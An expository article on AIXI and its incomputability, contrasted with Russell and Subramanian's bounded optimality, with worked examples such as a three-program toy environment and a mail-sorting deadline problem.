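# Bounded optimality and approximations of AIXI as targets for artificial general intelligence

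## AIXI and why it cannot be run

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, introduced by Marcus Hutter in 2000. It combines sequential decision theory, which covers how to act when the probabilities of outcomes are known, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which covers how to predict when they are unknown. The result is one equation for an agent that assumes only that some computer program could generate its surroundings. No computer can evaluate this equation. Some researchers still treat AIXI as the target for artificial general intelligence (a machine that can learn and act across a very wide range of tasks) and look for programs that approximate it. Bounded optimality is a rival standard, under which the target is the best program that a given machine can run.

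### Agent, environment and value

AIXI is defined for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a numerical reward. In each cycle $k$, the agent outputs an action $a_k$, and the environment returns a percept $e_k$, consisting of an observation $o_k$ (such as a camera image) and a reward $r_k$. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history, and its value is its expected total reward under a given probability distribution over environments.

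*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the setting with a coin game. In each cycle, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and it receives a reward of 1 if the guess is right. With fair coins, always guessing one head earns an average of 1/2 per cycle, while always guessing two earns 1/4. If the coins are biased, an agent that does not know this has to learn the bias from the history to do well.

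The sum of future rewards may be infinite unless it is limited in some way. The simplest limit is a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles. The number of cycles over which the agent adds up rewards is its horizon, and a short horizon can make an agent fail badly. For example, an agent that is rewarded only for winning a chess game and looks one cycle ahead has no reason to prefer one opening move to another. The usual alternative to a fixed lifetime is discounting, which multiplies a reward $i$ cycles away by $\gamma^i$, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten cycles away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred cycles away, so the agent in effect plans about 20 cycles ahead.

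Legg and Hutter object that any such constant is arbitrary, because for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. They prefer to allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. In one of their examples, a playground slide, resting at the bottom in cycle $k$ gives a reward of $2^{-k-4}$ and climbing gives none. Sliding down in the next cycle gives sixteen times the reward for resting in that cycle, but an agent with a horizon of one cycle never climbs to get it.

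### Program length and the universal prior

If the agent knew the true environment, it could find the best policy by search. The hard part is deciding what to believe before the evidence is in, because many hypotheses always fit the same data. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 continues with 10 if the rule is $2k$, but Legg and Hutter give a fourth-degree polynomial that also produces those four numbers and continues with 58. People prefer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler, and the theory needs a measure of simplicity that applies to any hypothesis.

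Program length supplies one. Fix a universal Turing machine $U$, a computer that can run any program, and call it the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ print it:

$$K(x) := \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. Most strings of that length have no description much shorter than themselves. Changing the reference machine changes $K$ by at most a constant, the length of a program that simulates one machine on the other. That constant can still greatly affect what an agent does.

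The universal prior gives each environment program $q$ the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight and ten extra bits reduce it about a thousandfold. Every program that fits the history keeps some weight, however long it is. Solomonoff's original version, for sequences that no agent influences, is the probability that $U$ prints a string beginning with $x$ when fair coin flips supply its program. The prior can also be written as a sum over probability distributions $\nu$, each with weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$. For sequence prediction, the two forms agree up to a constant factor, as *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes.

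Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, shows that a predictor using Solomonoff's prior has a bounded total error on any sequence that a program generates, even if the predictor doesn't know the program. The error at each step is the square of 1 minus the probability that the prior assigned to the symbol that then appeared. Over the whole infinite sequence, these errors add up to at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2$ times the complexity of the sequence. For a binary sequence with a 100-bit program, the bound is about 35. Each step on which the correct bit had a probability below one half adds more than 1/4 to the sum, so there can be at most 138 such steps.

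Hutter concedes in the same work that no comparable bound holds for an agent that acts. An agent's actions determine which percepts it receives, whereas a predictor sees the same sequence whatever it predicts.

### The equation, one operation at a time

Begin with a known environment $\mu$ and a lifetime of $m$ cycles. The value of a history $h$, if the agent acts as well as possible from there on, is

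$$V(h) = \max_{a} \sum_{e} \mu(e \mid h, a)\,\bigl[r + V(hae)\bigr]$$

with $V = 0$ once the lifetime is over. For each action, the sum averages over the percepts that might follow, counting the reward that arrives at once and the value of the longer history. The maximum then picks the best action. Because $V$ appears on both sides, the calculation alternates between the two operations down to the last cycle. Computer scientists call this an expectimax search. It resembles the search of a chess program, with an average over chance where the chess program assumes the opponent's best reply.

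AIXI replaces $\mu$, which the agent does not know, with a mixture $\xi$ of all environment programs:

$$\xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m}) := \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $e_{1:m}$ is the sequence of percepts from cycles 1 to $m$, and the sum runs over the programs that return exactly these percepts in response to the actions $a_{1:m}$. The programs are deterministic, but the sum still covers environments with computable probabilities, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

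AIXI needs no separate learning mechanism. The probability of the next percept is the total weight of the programs that fit the history with that percept added, divided by the total weight of those that fit the history alone. When a program's output disagrees with what happened, AIXI permanently drops that program from the sum, and the rest keep their relative weights. This is Bayes' rule for hypotheses that assign each percept a probability of 0 or 1.

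Written out without the recursion, the result is the form that Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, calls AIXI in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \bigl[r_k + \cdots + r_m\bigr] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m}) = e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The innermost sum weights one possible complete history of actions and percepts by the programs that would produce it. The bracketed term is the total reward still to come in that history. The alternating sums and maxima work backwards from cycle $m$ to cycle $k$, and $\arg\max$ returns the action with the highest resulting value. The formula omits the division that would turn the weights into probabilities because the divisor is the same for every candidate action.

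### Three programs

As a toy example, suppose there are only three environment programs, with lengths of 3, 5 and 5 bits, and the agent chooses between actions L and R. In the 3-bit program, L gives a reward of 1 and R gives 0. In both 5-bit programs, R gives a reward of 1 and L gives 0.

The weights are $2^{-3} = 4/32$ for the short program and $2^{-5} = 1/32$ for each of the longer ones, for a total of 6/32. With one cycle to go, the value of L is $(4/32)/(6/32) = 2/3$ and the value of R is $(2/32)/(6/32) = 1/3$. The agent chooses L, although R is better under two of the three programs.

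If L then goes unrewarded, the 3-bit program drops out because it predicted a reward of 1. The two 5-bit programs now have weight 1/2 each, so the values become 0 for L and 1 for R, and the agent switches to R after a single percept.

At the start, with two cycles to go, the alternation of averages and maxima begins to matter. If the agent chooses L first, it gets a reward with probability 2/3, then repeats L and ends with a total of 2. With probability 1/3 it gets nothing, then switches to R and ends with 1. Choosing L first is therefore worth $\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1 = 5/3$. The same calculation gives 4/3 for choosing R first. The best plan fixed in advance, L in both cycles, is also worth 4/3. Choosing L first is worth 1/3 more than this plan because the agent can respond to what the first cycle reveals.

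The reversal would be less clear-cut under the full universal prior. Infinitely many longer programs would still be consistent with an unrewarded L, including programs that reward L in every cycle but the first, and the agent's choice would depend on their combined weights.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter used the same ingredients to score agents of any kind. They began from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into

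$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where $E$ is the set of computable environments with bounded total reward, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$. The score rewards breadth. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would score very low, since chess is one environment of modest weight and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has paid best after each observation.

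AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence by construction. The score is a weighted sum of a policy's values over environments, which equals the policy's value under the mixture of those environments, and AIXI is the policy that maximises value under the universal prior. This result holds as long as the score and the agent share a reference machine, a class of environments and a way of counting future reward. It is not independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent, because Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations. Hutter's claim in 2003 was more careful than the slogan "most intelligent agent". He wrote that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal, and that a proof would have to show that the ordering reliably ranks agents by intelligence.

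AIXI's maximum score is an average over environments, so a worse agent can still beat it in a particular one. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner points at twenty $10 notes in turn, asks "Yes or no?" and hands over the note whenever the player says yes. After twelve rounds any sensible player says yes, but a yes in round 13 gets the player shot, and a dull player who has missed the pattern may survive. An agent scores highly by choosing what the evidence and a preference for simplicity support, and that choice sometimes turns out badly.

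Researchers still use the idea in work on advanced AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, treats "Universal AI" as the theoretical endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence that extends beyond the human level.

### Why no program computes AIXI

The amount of computation required would alone rule AIXI out in practice. With two actions, two percepts and a lifetime of 100 cycles, the search covers $4^{100}$ histories, about $10^{60}$. Hutter had in mind an agent with video input, and estimated that it would have around $2^{65536}$ possible action-percept pairs in a single cycle.

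A faster computer would not remove the deeper obstacle, which already arises in computing $K$, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. One can run all programs side by side and lower the estimate whenever a shorter one prints the string. But some shorter program may still be running, and no general method can tell whether it will ever finish. Alan Turing proved that this problem, known as the halting problem, is unsolvable. AIXI's mixture has the same problem, because deciding which programs fit a history means waiting for programs that may never produce the required output.

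Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that no program can compute AIXI's policy, whichever reference machine is used. Suppose a program could. One could then write an environment that contains a copy of that program, gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what the copy would do, and gives reward 1 in every cycle after the first deviation. This environment is computable, so it has some prior weight $w$ above zero. In this environment, AIXI follows its policy and always receives reward 0. It also learns to predict the percepts that follow from its policy, so the value it assigns to continuing approaches 0 and eventually falls below $w$. But this environment is consistent with every percept so far, so its weight after updating is still at least $w$, and under that hypothesis a deviation brings reward 1 in every later cycle. Deviating therefore has a value of at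 least $w$, which is more than continuing, so the policy is not optimal. This contradicts the definition of AIXI, so no such program exists.

### Computable in the limit

Incomputable quantities differ in how far they are from being computable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) defines the grades. A function is estimable if a program can approximate it to any precision chosen in advance. It is lower semicomputable if a program can produce rising estimates that converge to it, and limit-computable if a program can produce estimates that converge to it in any way. In the limit-computable case, one can stop the program at any time and read off an answer, which will be close to correct if the program has run long enough, but there is no general way to know how long that is.

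Solomonoff's prior is lower semicomputable because it can be approximated from below by running all programs in parallel and adding the weight of each one as soon as it prints the string. The probability of the next symbol is a ratio of two such sums. This ratio can move up or down while both sums are still rising, and it is only limit-computable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, worked out how computable several versions of the prior are.

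Leike and Hutter found two further difficulties for AIXI. One is that two actions can have exactly the same value. Either will do, but a program that only has converging estimates of their values may keep changing which one it ranks higher and never settle on an action. This problem goes away if the policy's value only has to stay always within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best, because the program can stop comparing once both estimates are close enough.

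The other difficulty comes from environments that end. A program may stop producing percepts, and Hutter's original definition of value for an infinite horizon counts only the rewards in histories that never end. Leike and Hutter show how odd this is with an example in which one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while the other gives a tiny reward followed by zeros forever. Under the original definition, the second action is better. They propose a recursive definition that counts each reward as it arrives. With non-negative rewards, the sum can then only grow as the calculation looks further ahead, so the value can again be computed in the limit.

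Leike and Hutter's results use the levels of the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how unsolvable they are. A problem is limit-computable if a computer could solve it with an oracle for the halting problem, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program halts. Each higher level needs an oracle for the halting problem of machines that already have the oracle from the level below. The table gives the lowest level at which Leike and Hutter place each agent.

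| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows its environment, which never ends | limit-computable | computable |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime | one level above limit-computable | limit-computable |
| AIXI, infinite horizon, original definition | two levels above | one level above |
| AIXI, infinite horizon, recursive definition | one level above | limit-computable |

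Planning in a known environment, as in the top row, takes a lot of computation, but a program can do it to any stated precision. AIXI cannot be run because it has to learn from all programs at once, including those that never produce an output.

These placements also correct Hutter's 2012 statement that AIXI's actions are limit-computable through the one-line equation. For a finite lifetime, the values in that equation are limit-computable, but the exact choice of action may not be, because actions can tie in value. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not limit-computable only for the original infinite-horizon definition, and only on certain reference machines. For every reference machine, they prove the weaker result that AIXI is incomputable.

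Leike and Hutter's positive result is the near-optimal agent in the bottom row. They hold that an ideal must be at least limit-computable to guide practical research, and this version of AIXI is. They add that $\varepsilon$ can shrink over time at any computable rate, so the agent's value converges to the optimum. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) later identified conditions under which value functions are lower semicomputable, which is a stronger property than limit-computability, but this does not directly improve the result for near-optimal AIXI.

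Limit computability is a lenient test, however, because an agent has to act at some point and the test sets no deadline by which its current choice must be a good one. Leike and Hutter show that on some reference machines the lack of a deadline is unavoidable. They construct an environment in which the agent faces coded questions. One action gives a reward of 1/2 from then on. The other gives a reward of 1 if a certain search over the whole numbers succeeds, and otherwise the environment ends. If the reference machine gives this environment enough weight, the two actions differ in value by at least 1/8, so any policy within 1/9 of the optimum has to answer every question correctly. Some of these families of questions are as hard as the halting problem, so no program can answer every question in them.

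Hutter described AIXI in 2012 as a "gold standard" that practical general-purpose programs should aim for. But the definition ranks policies purely by the reward they collect and ignores the computation needed to find them. Leike and Hutter point out that for any one fixed lifetime the optimal policy is a finite table of actions, so a program containing that table exists. However, no general method finds the table, and for any interesting lifetime no physical memory could hold it. AIXItl, Hutter's computable substitute, limits the length and running time of the programs it considers and keeps the rest of the ideal. Whether that is the right fix depends on what we should require of a machine with fixed memory and speed that has to act before it has finished computing, which AIXI's equation does not specify.

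## Bounded optimality: the best program for a given machine

AIXI's equation leaves out the time and resources that computation takes, as if the environment waited in each cycle until the agent had chosen an action. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a paper about agents that can do only a limited amount of computational work, contrasts them with AIXI for this reason.

Because the world keeps changing while a physical machine computes, Russell and Subramanian (1995) proposed a different ideal, bounded optimality, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They proposed that designers of intelligent systems should look for the program that performs best on the particular machine that will run it, and they proved that certain simple agents meet this standard.

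### Four standards of rationality

Russell and Subramanian compared four properties that research on artificial intelligence might aim for.

A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed so far. Utility is a number that expresses how good an outcome is, and AIXI's total reward is one example. The agent calculates the expectation from its own beliefs, so it doesn't need to know everything, but it must do this instantly. Physical agents take time to choose an action, so none of them is perfectly rational except in trivial environments. AIXI is perfectly rational, with the universal prior as its initial beliefs.

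A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the action that would have been best when it began to deliberate. Russell and Subramanian thought that most AI research of their time followed this standard. Researchers designed programs that were correct in principle, then tried to speed them up. The standard sets no time limit, so a calculatively rational chess program finds the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long. AIXI's policy doesn't meet even this standard, because no program computes it.

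A metalevel rational agent also optimises its own deliberation. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1971 as maximising expected utility while taking into account the time and effort that deliberation takes. On Russell and Subramanian's reading, the agent carries out whichever computation leads to the best result for each decision. In chess with a time limit for each move, a metalevel rational program explores exactly those future positions that lead it to the best move it could select within the limit.

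Metalevel rationality does not count the computation needed to find the right computation, and deciding what to think about is often harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian add that a metalevel rational program would usually play the same move as a perfectly rational one. One of the explorations that fit within the time limit will probably happen to end on the best move, and a metalevel rational program must choose that exploration, even if further thought would have changed its move. Taken literally, the standard is therefore little easier to meet than perfect rationality. Rough approximations, such as rules that limit how far a chess program looks ahead, are still useful in practice, but Russell and Subramanian saw no reason to think that these rules were optimal.

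Bounded optimality applies to programs instead of individual actions or computations. A bounded-optimal program may act badly in some situations, as long as no other program on the same machine does better overall. Russell and Subramanian evaluate programs because a designer controls only the program, which then determines the actions and computations. A standard that specifies those directly may require something that no program can do.

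The wider idea of limited rationality is older. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s to criticize economists' assumption that people are perfectly rational. Simon mainly studied agents that deliberate until they find a solution that meets a preset "aspiration level". For certain problems one could calculate the best level, but the rest of the agent's design was fixed. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, proposed weighing the benefit of more computation against the loss from acting on a partial result. In the same year he used the term "bounded optimality" for the best use of computation under given assumptions about the expected problems and the available resources. Russell and Subramanian made the idea precise by specifying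 which programs to compare and how to score them.

### Programs and feasible policies

Russell and Subramanian distinguish what an agent does from the program that makes it do so. An agent function gives an action for every history of percepts. It is a policy whose input leaves out past actions, since the agent could work them out from the percepts.

An architecture $M$ is a fixed interpreter that runs programs. In each time step, it takes a program $l$, the program's internal state $i$ and the current percept $o$. It then executes a finite number of instructions and returns a new internal state and an action:

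$$M : (l, i, o) \mapsto (i', a)$$

The action may be null because the program is still working. The environment moves on regardless, so an action that finally appears may be a response to a percept from many steps earlier. Running $l$ on $M$ from one step to the next produces a policy, written $Agent(l, M)$. A policy is feasible on $M$ if some program produces it there:

$$Feasible(M) = \{f : f = Agent(l, M) \text{ for some } l \in \mathcal{L}_M\}$$

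Here $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the finite set of programs that $M$ can run. A policy is feasible only if a program returns each action at the right moment. This is much stricter than computability, which only requires that a program eventually return its output.

To score a program, the designer specifies a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$, a probability $p(E)$ for each environment in it, and a utility function on what happens. The value $V$ of a policy or program is its expected utility over these environments. A perfectly rational agent has the policy

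$$f_{\mathrm{opt}} = \arg\max_{f} V(f, \mathbf{E})$$

while a bounded-optimal agent has the program

$$l_{\mathrm{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Both definitions maximise the same value, but $f_{\mathrm{opt}}$ is chosen from all agent functions and $l_{\mathrm{opt}}$ only from programs that run on machine $M$. If the designer uses the universal prior as $p$ and total reward as the utility, with one cycle per time step, then $f_{\mathrm{opt}}$ is AIXI's policy and $l_{\mathrm{opt}}$ is the program whose value on $M$ is closest to AIXI's.

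Russell and Subramanian illustrate the difference with an ordinary personal computer that plays chess against grandmasters under tournament rules. The best policy maximises expected points, which depend on the clock as well as the moves. They claim that no program can play this way. A program that searches every line of play to the end and picks the best move is easy to write, but it does not produce the best policy because it runs out of time and loses.

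A best program still exists. If the computer has 8 megabytes of memory, which is $2^{26}$ bits, it can hold any one of $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of these programs do not play legal chess, but the set is finite, so at least one of them has the highest expected score under tournament conditions. Russell and Subramanian do not identify it.

Limits on memory can also change which behaviour is best. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If two players with unlimited computation play a known number of rounds, the only stable outcome is that they always defect. Abraham Neyman showed that players can sustain near-complete cooperation if they are finite automata, machines with a fixed number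 of internal states, and that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds. Russell and Subramanian regard this as essentially a result about bounded optimality, since it concerns choosing a program under a memory limit.

### Sorting mail against the clock

To prove that a given program is bounded-optimal, Russell and Subramanian needed a much simpler problem than chess. They chose an automated mail sorter, which scans the address on a letter and sends the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Each letter is a separate episode, so the choice made for one does not affect the next.

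They also restricted the machine to programs that are fixed sequences of decision procedures, such as neural networks of different sizes that read the address. Each procedure has a run time in seconds and a quality, which is the expected reward from following its recommendation. The machine runs the procedures in order. When it has to act, it follows the highest-quality procedure that has finished.

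Russell and Subramanian give an example with three procedures. A has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, B has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and C has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. The best program depends on how time affects utility.

Russell and Subramanian prove that when the deadline is known, the best program is the single procedure of highest quality that finishes in time. For a deadline of 6 seconds, that is procedure B.

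If each second instead lowers the score by a fixed amount $c$, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality minus time penalty, $q_i - c\,t_i$. With $c = 0.05$, A scores 0.10, B 0.25 and C 0.35, so the agent should run C.

Running procedures in sequence can help when the deadline is random. Russell and Subramanian assume that a signal announces the deadline and that the agent can then act immediately. In the mail sorter, the signal is the arrival of the next letter. A program's value is a sum with one term for each procedure. The term is the probability that the deadline falls after that procedure finishes but before the next one does, multiplied by the quality of the best procedure finished so far.

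Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds. If the machine runs A, B and C in order, A finishes after 2 seconds and B after 7. C would finish after 14 seconds, which is always past the deadline. The deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds with probability 0.5, which contributes $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.10$. It falls after 7 seconds with probability 0.3, which contributes $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$. The sequence is worth the sum, 0.25. The same formula gives the value of every other program that runs the procedures in order of quality.

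| Program | Finishing times (seconds) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.16 |
| B | 5 | 0.25 |
| C | 7 | 0.21 |
| A, B | 2, 7 | 0.25 |
| A, C | 2, 9 | 0.21 |
| B, C | 5, 12 | 0.25 |
| A, B, C | 2, 7, 14 | 0.25 |

Four programs, including B alone, share the top value, so all four are bounded-optimal. The highest-quality procedure by itself is not among them, because it often fails to finish.

The ties arise because quality in this example is exactly proportional to run time. Running A before B gives the agent something to act on during the 5 seconds that B takes, which adds $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.10$. It also delays B by 2 seconds, which subtracts $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.10$. If A had quality 0.3 instead, running A and then B would be worth 0.30, while the best single procedure would be worth only 0.25. Running a quick procedure first therefore helps if it has higher quality per second of run time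 than the slower one.

### Finding the best sequence

With more procedures, the table becomes too long to write out. Russell and Subramanian first show that there is always an optimal sequence that runs its procedures in order of increasing quality, because running a worse procedure after a better one only wastes time. That leaves $2^n$ candidates for $n$ procedures, which is about a trillion when $n$ is 40.

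They avoid checking every candidate by building up the best sequences step by step. Suppose a sequence ends with a procedure of quality $q_k$, and the designer adds one of quality $q_i$ that finishes at time $t$. The addition only matters if the deadline falls after $t$, and in those cases it raises the quality from $q_k$ to $q_i$. Its contribution is therefore

$$(q_i - q_k)\,\Pr(\text{deadline after } t)$$

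In the example, A alone is worth $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. Adding B contributes $(0.5 - 0.2) \times 0.3 = 0.09$, which again gives a total of 0.25. An algorithm only needs to store the best value for each final procedure and finishing time, and it can compute each entry from earlier ones. This takes time proportional to $n^2 L$, where $L$ is the sum of all the run times. For deadlines with a uniform or exponential distribution, Russell and Subramanian give methods whose computation time depends only on $n$.

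Russell and Subramanian tested the method in a simulation of the mail sorter with 40 networks, whose run times ranged from 1 to 40 seconds. They assumed that a network with run time $t$ reads an address correctly with probability $1 - e^{-0.9t}$, so each extra second improves accuracy by less. The machine could also reject a letter without reading it. Both the optimal sequence and the best single network performed best at about six letters per minute, and at that rate the sequence gained about 7% more utility per second on the same hardware. In another test, they kept the average time between letters at 20 seconds but made the arrivals less regular. The optimal sequence's performance barely fell, and its lead over the single network grew. These gains depend on the assumed accuracy curve, and Russell and Subramanian did not measure them on a real sorter.

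The proofs also assume that the designer already has the procedures and knows their qualities. Russell and Subramanian partly relax this assumption by letting a separate algorithm learn the procedures and estimate their qualities from examples. If each learned procedure is within $\epsilon$ of the best one with the same run time, and each quality estimate is within $\epsilon_q$ of the truth, the program built from them falls short of the optimum by at most $\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$. The estimation error counts twice because the designer may overrate the chosen sequence and underrate a better one. The bound holds with high probability if the algorithm has enough examples, but it excludes learning time.

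### Asymptotic bounded optimality

Strict bounded optimality depends on every detail of the machine. A change that saves one instruction can make a different program optimal. When computer scientists study ordinary algorithms, they avoid this problem by ignoring constant factors. They care whether the time to sort a list grows in proportion to $n \log n$ or $n^2$, but not whether one version takes twice as long as another.

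Russell and Subramanian define a similar relaxation for agents. Let $n$ measure the complexity of an environment, and let $V^*(l, M, n, \mathbf{E})$ be the lowest value that program $l$ obtains on machine $M$ in any environment of complexity $n$. The program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every rival program $l'$ and every $n > n_0$,

$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \geq V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

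where $kM$ is a copy of $M$ that runs $k$ times faster. In other words, on all sufficiently complex problems, the program on the faster machine does at least as well as any other program on the original one. Russell and Subramanian also define versions with extra memory in place of extra speed, and with average performance in place of the worst case.

The constant multiplies the machine's speed rather than the program's running time because many of these programs determine when they stop, and a late answer may be worthless. When utility depends only on correctness and running time, and falls as running time grows, the definition reduces to the usual one for algorithms: a program is asymptotically bounded-optimal exactly when its worst-case running time is within a constant factor of the best possible.

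### One program for every deadline

With this relaxation, a single program can cope with many kinds of time pressure, and Russell and Subramanian call such a program universal. The term refers only to how utility changes with time, so the program still applies to only one class of environments. The ranking of actions also cannot depend on when the agent acts.

The construction comes from earlier work by Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein. The designer finds a good program for each of a series of known deadlines, each twice as long as the last, and joins the programs end to end. For example, given procedures A, B and C, the best program for a deadline of 1 second does nothing, the best for 2 seconds and for 4 seconds runs A, and the best for 8 seconds runs C. The universal program runs these four programs in order of deadline.

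Doubling the deadlines limits how much time the universal program can waste. Suppose a rival program acts at time $t$. The first deadline that is at least $t$ is less than $2t$, since otherwise the previous deadline would also have been at least $t$. All the deadlines up to that point add up to less than twice the last one, and so to less than $4t$. A machine that is four times faster therefore completes all of these programs by time $t$. If the programs are themselves only asymptotically bounded-optimal, and program $j$ needs a machine $k_j$ times faster, the total speed factor is $4 \max_j k_j$, provided the $k_j$ have a common upper bound.

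In the example, the universal program on the faster machine finishes A after 0.5 seconds and C after 2.75 seconds. At every moment, its answer is at least as good as the one that running A and then B would give on the original machine. If the deadline is uniform between 0 and 10 seconds, the universal program's expected value is about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine. On the original machine, the universal program would finish C only after 11 seconds, and its expected value would be 0.16. Asymptotic bounded optimality therefore guarantees good performance after an upgrade but allows a large loss on the designer's current machine.

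No such schedule can achieve a factor below four for one problem on one processor. Angelopoulos and López-Ortiz (2018), in *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving*, credit the proof to Zilberstein and colleagues and define the factor as the increase in processor speed that makes up for not knowing when the interruption will come. A general formula they cite gives a factor of about 2.6 when two processors work on one problem, and 6.75 when one processor must be ready with an answer to either of two problems.

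The universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal announces the deadline, the program acts when the signal comes. If the value of an answer instead falls steadily with time, there is no such signal, and the best time to stop depends on how fast the value falls. For this case, Russell and Subramanian give the program an aspiration level, as in Simon's work, set to the answer quality that the best program for that rate would reach. The universal program acts once it has an answer at least that good. Setting the level still requires someone to supply information about the time pressure. Russell and Subramanian's proofs do not cover deadlines that arrive without warning.

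Russell and Subramanian saw universal programs mainly as building blocks for larger systems, in which the output of one component becomes the input of another. The designer of such a system has to divide the available time among the components. Zilberstein and Russell had found that the number of steps needed to work out this division is proportional to the size of the system if the components form a tree with limited branching. The doubling construction can extend this result from known deadlines to unknown ones.

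### What the designer has to supply

The definition of bounded optimality leaves the machine, the environments and the utility function to the designer, and the best program can change with any of them. In the deadline example, B is one of the best programs, but on a machine four times faster it is worth 0.44, while C is worth 0.58. The chess program that scores best against grandmasters may not score best against beginners. Unlike AIXI's definition, the definition of bounded optimality specifies no prior.

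The utility function is also external to the agent. The designer uses it to specify what they want, and the program need not represent it. If the function is badly chosen, a bounded-optimal program would pursue the wrong outcome as effectively as its machine allowed.

Even when the designer has settled all three, the definition gives no method for finding the program. A best chess program exists because the computer can hold only finitely many programs, but testing them one by one is impossible. For the mail sorter, Russell and Subramanian could find the optimum because their machine runs only sequences of ready-made procedures with known run times and qualities. Their theorems show that a sequence is better than any other sequence of those procedures, but other code might still do better on the same hardware.

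Bounded optimality also does not count the computation used to design the program. The limits of $M$ apply only to the finished program, so the designer may use any amount of computation on other machines to find it. Metalevel rationality has a similar weakness, since it does not count the work of choosing the best computation. The omission is easier to defend in bounded optimality, because the designer searches once and the agent may then use the program for millions of decisions. But if no available computer can carry out the search, the existence of an optimal program is of little practical help. Using the universal prior would make the search harder still, since no program can calculate exactly how well each candidate would score.

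Russell and Subramanian accepted that strict bounded optimality would be hard to achieve for a larger space of programs. They expected the best designs to be "rather arcane" and thought learning would play a large part in finding them. They also doubted that designs based on calculative rationality were good starting points.

### Later versions and related results

Russell restated the case in *Rationality and Intelligence* (1997) and updated it in 2016. He argued that bounded optimality is closer than perfect rationality to what people informally mean by intelligence, and that it narrows the gap between theory and practice. *Defining Intelligence* describes his research programme, which begins by finding the best programs for very restricted machines and environments. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) applies the same four standards to software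 that selects and configures learning algorithms.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) proposes a standard for agents that face decisions repeatedly and cannot work out every consequence of what they know. An agent must learn to solve these decision problems approximately optimally in the limit, but it need not be the best program for a fixed machine. In one example, an option pays off according to a digit of $\pi$ that the agent has no time to calculate. If the agent cannot predict such digits better than chance, it can reasonably treat them as random, although their values are fixed. Because the standard concerns the limit, it does not set a level of performance that the agent must reach by any particular date.

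Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that limiting a policy's computation can make its performance arbitrarily worse. They represent a policy as a program that must choose its action within a number of steps set by the length of the current state's description. For an $n$-bit description, one policy might have a budget proportional to $n^3$ steps and another a budget of $n^2$ steps. Their theorem implies that there is a task in which the optimal policy fits within the larger budget, while every policy with the smaller budget does arbitrarily worse. The proof relies on a classical result that computers with sufficiently more time can solve problems that computers with less time cannot.

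They also proved that the disadvantage need not show up in training. On some tasks, the best policy with the smaller budget matches the optimal policy throughout training, then does arbitrarily worse on infinitely many test tasks that take more steps to complete.

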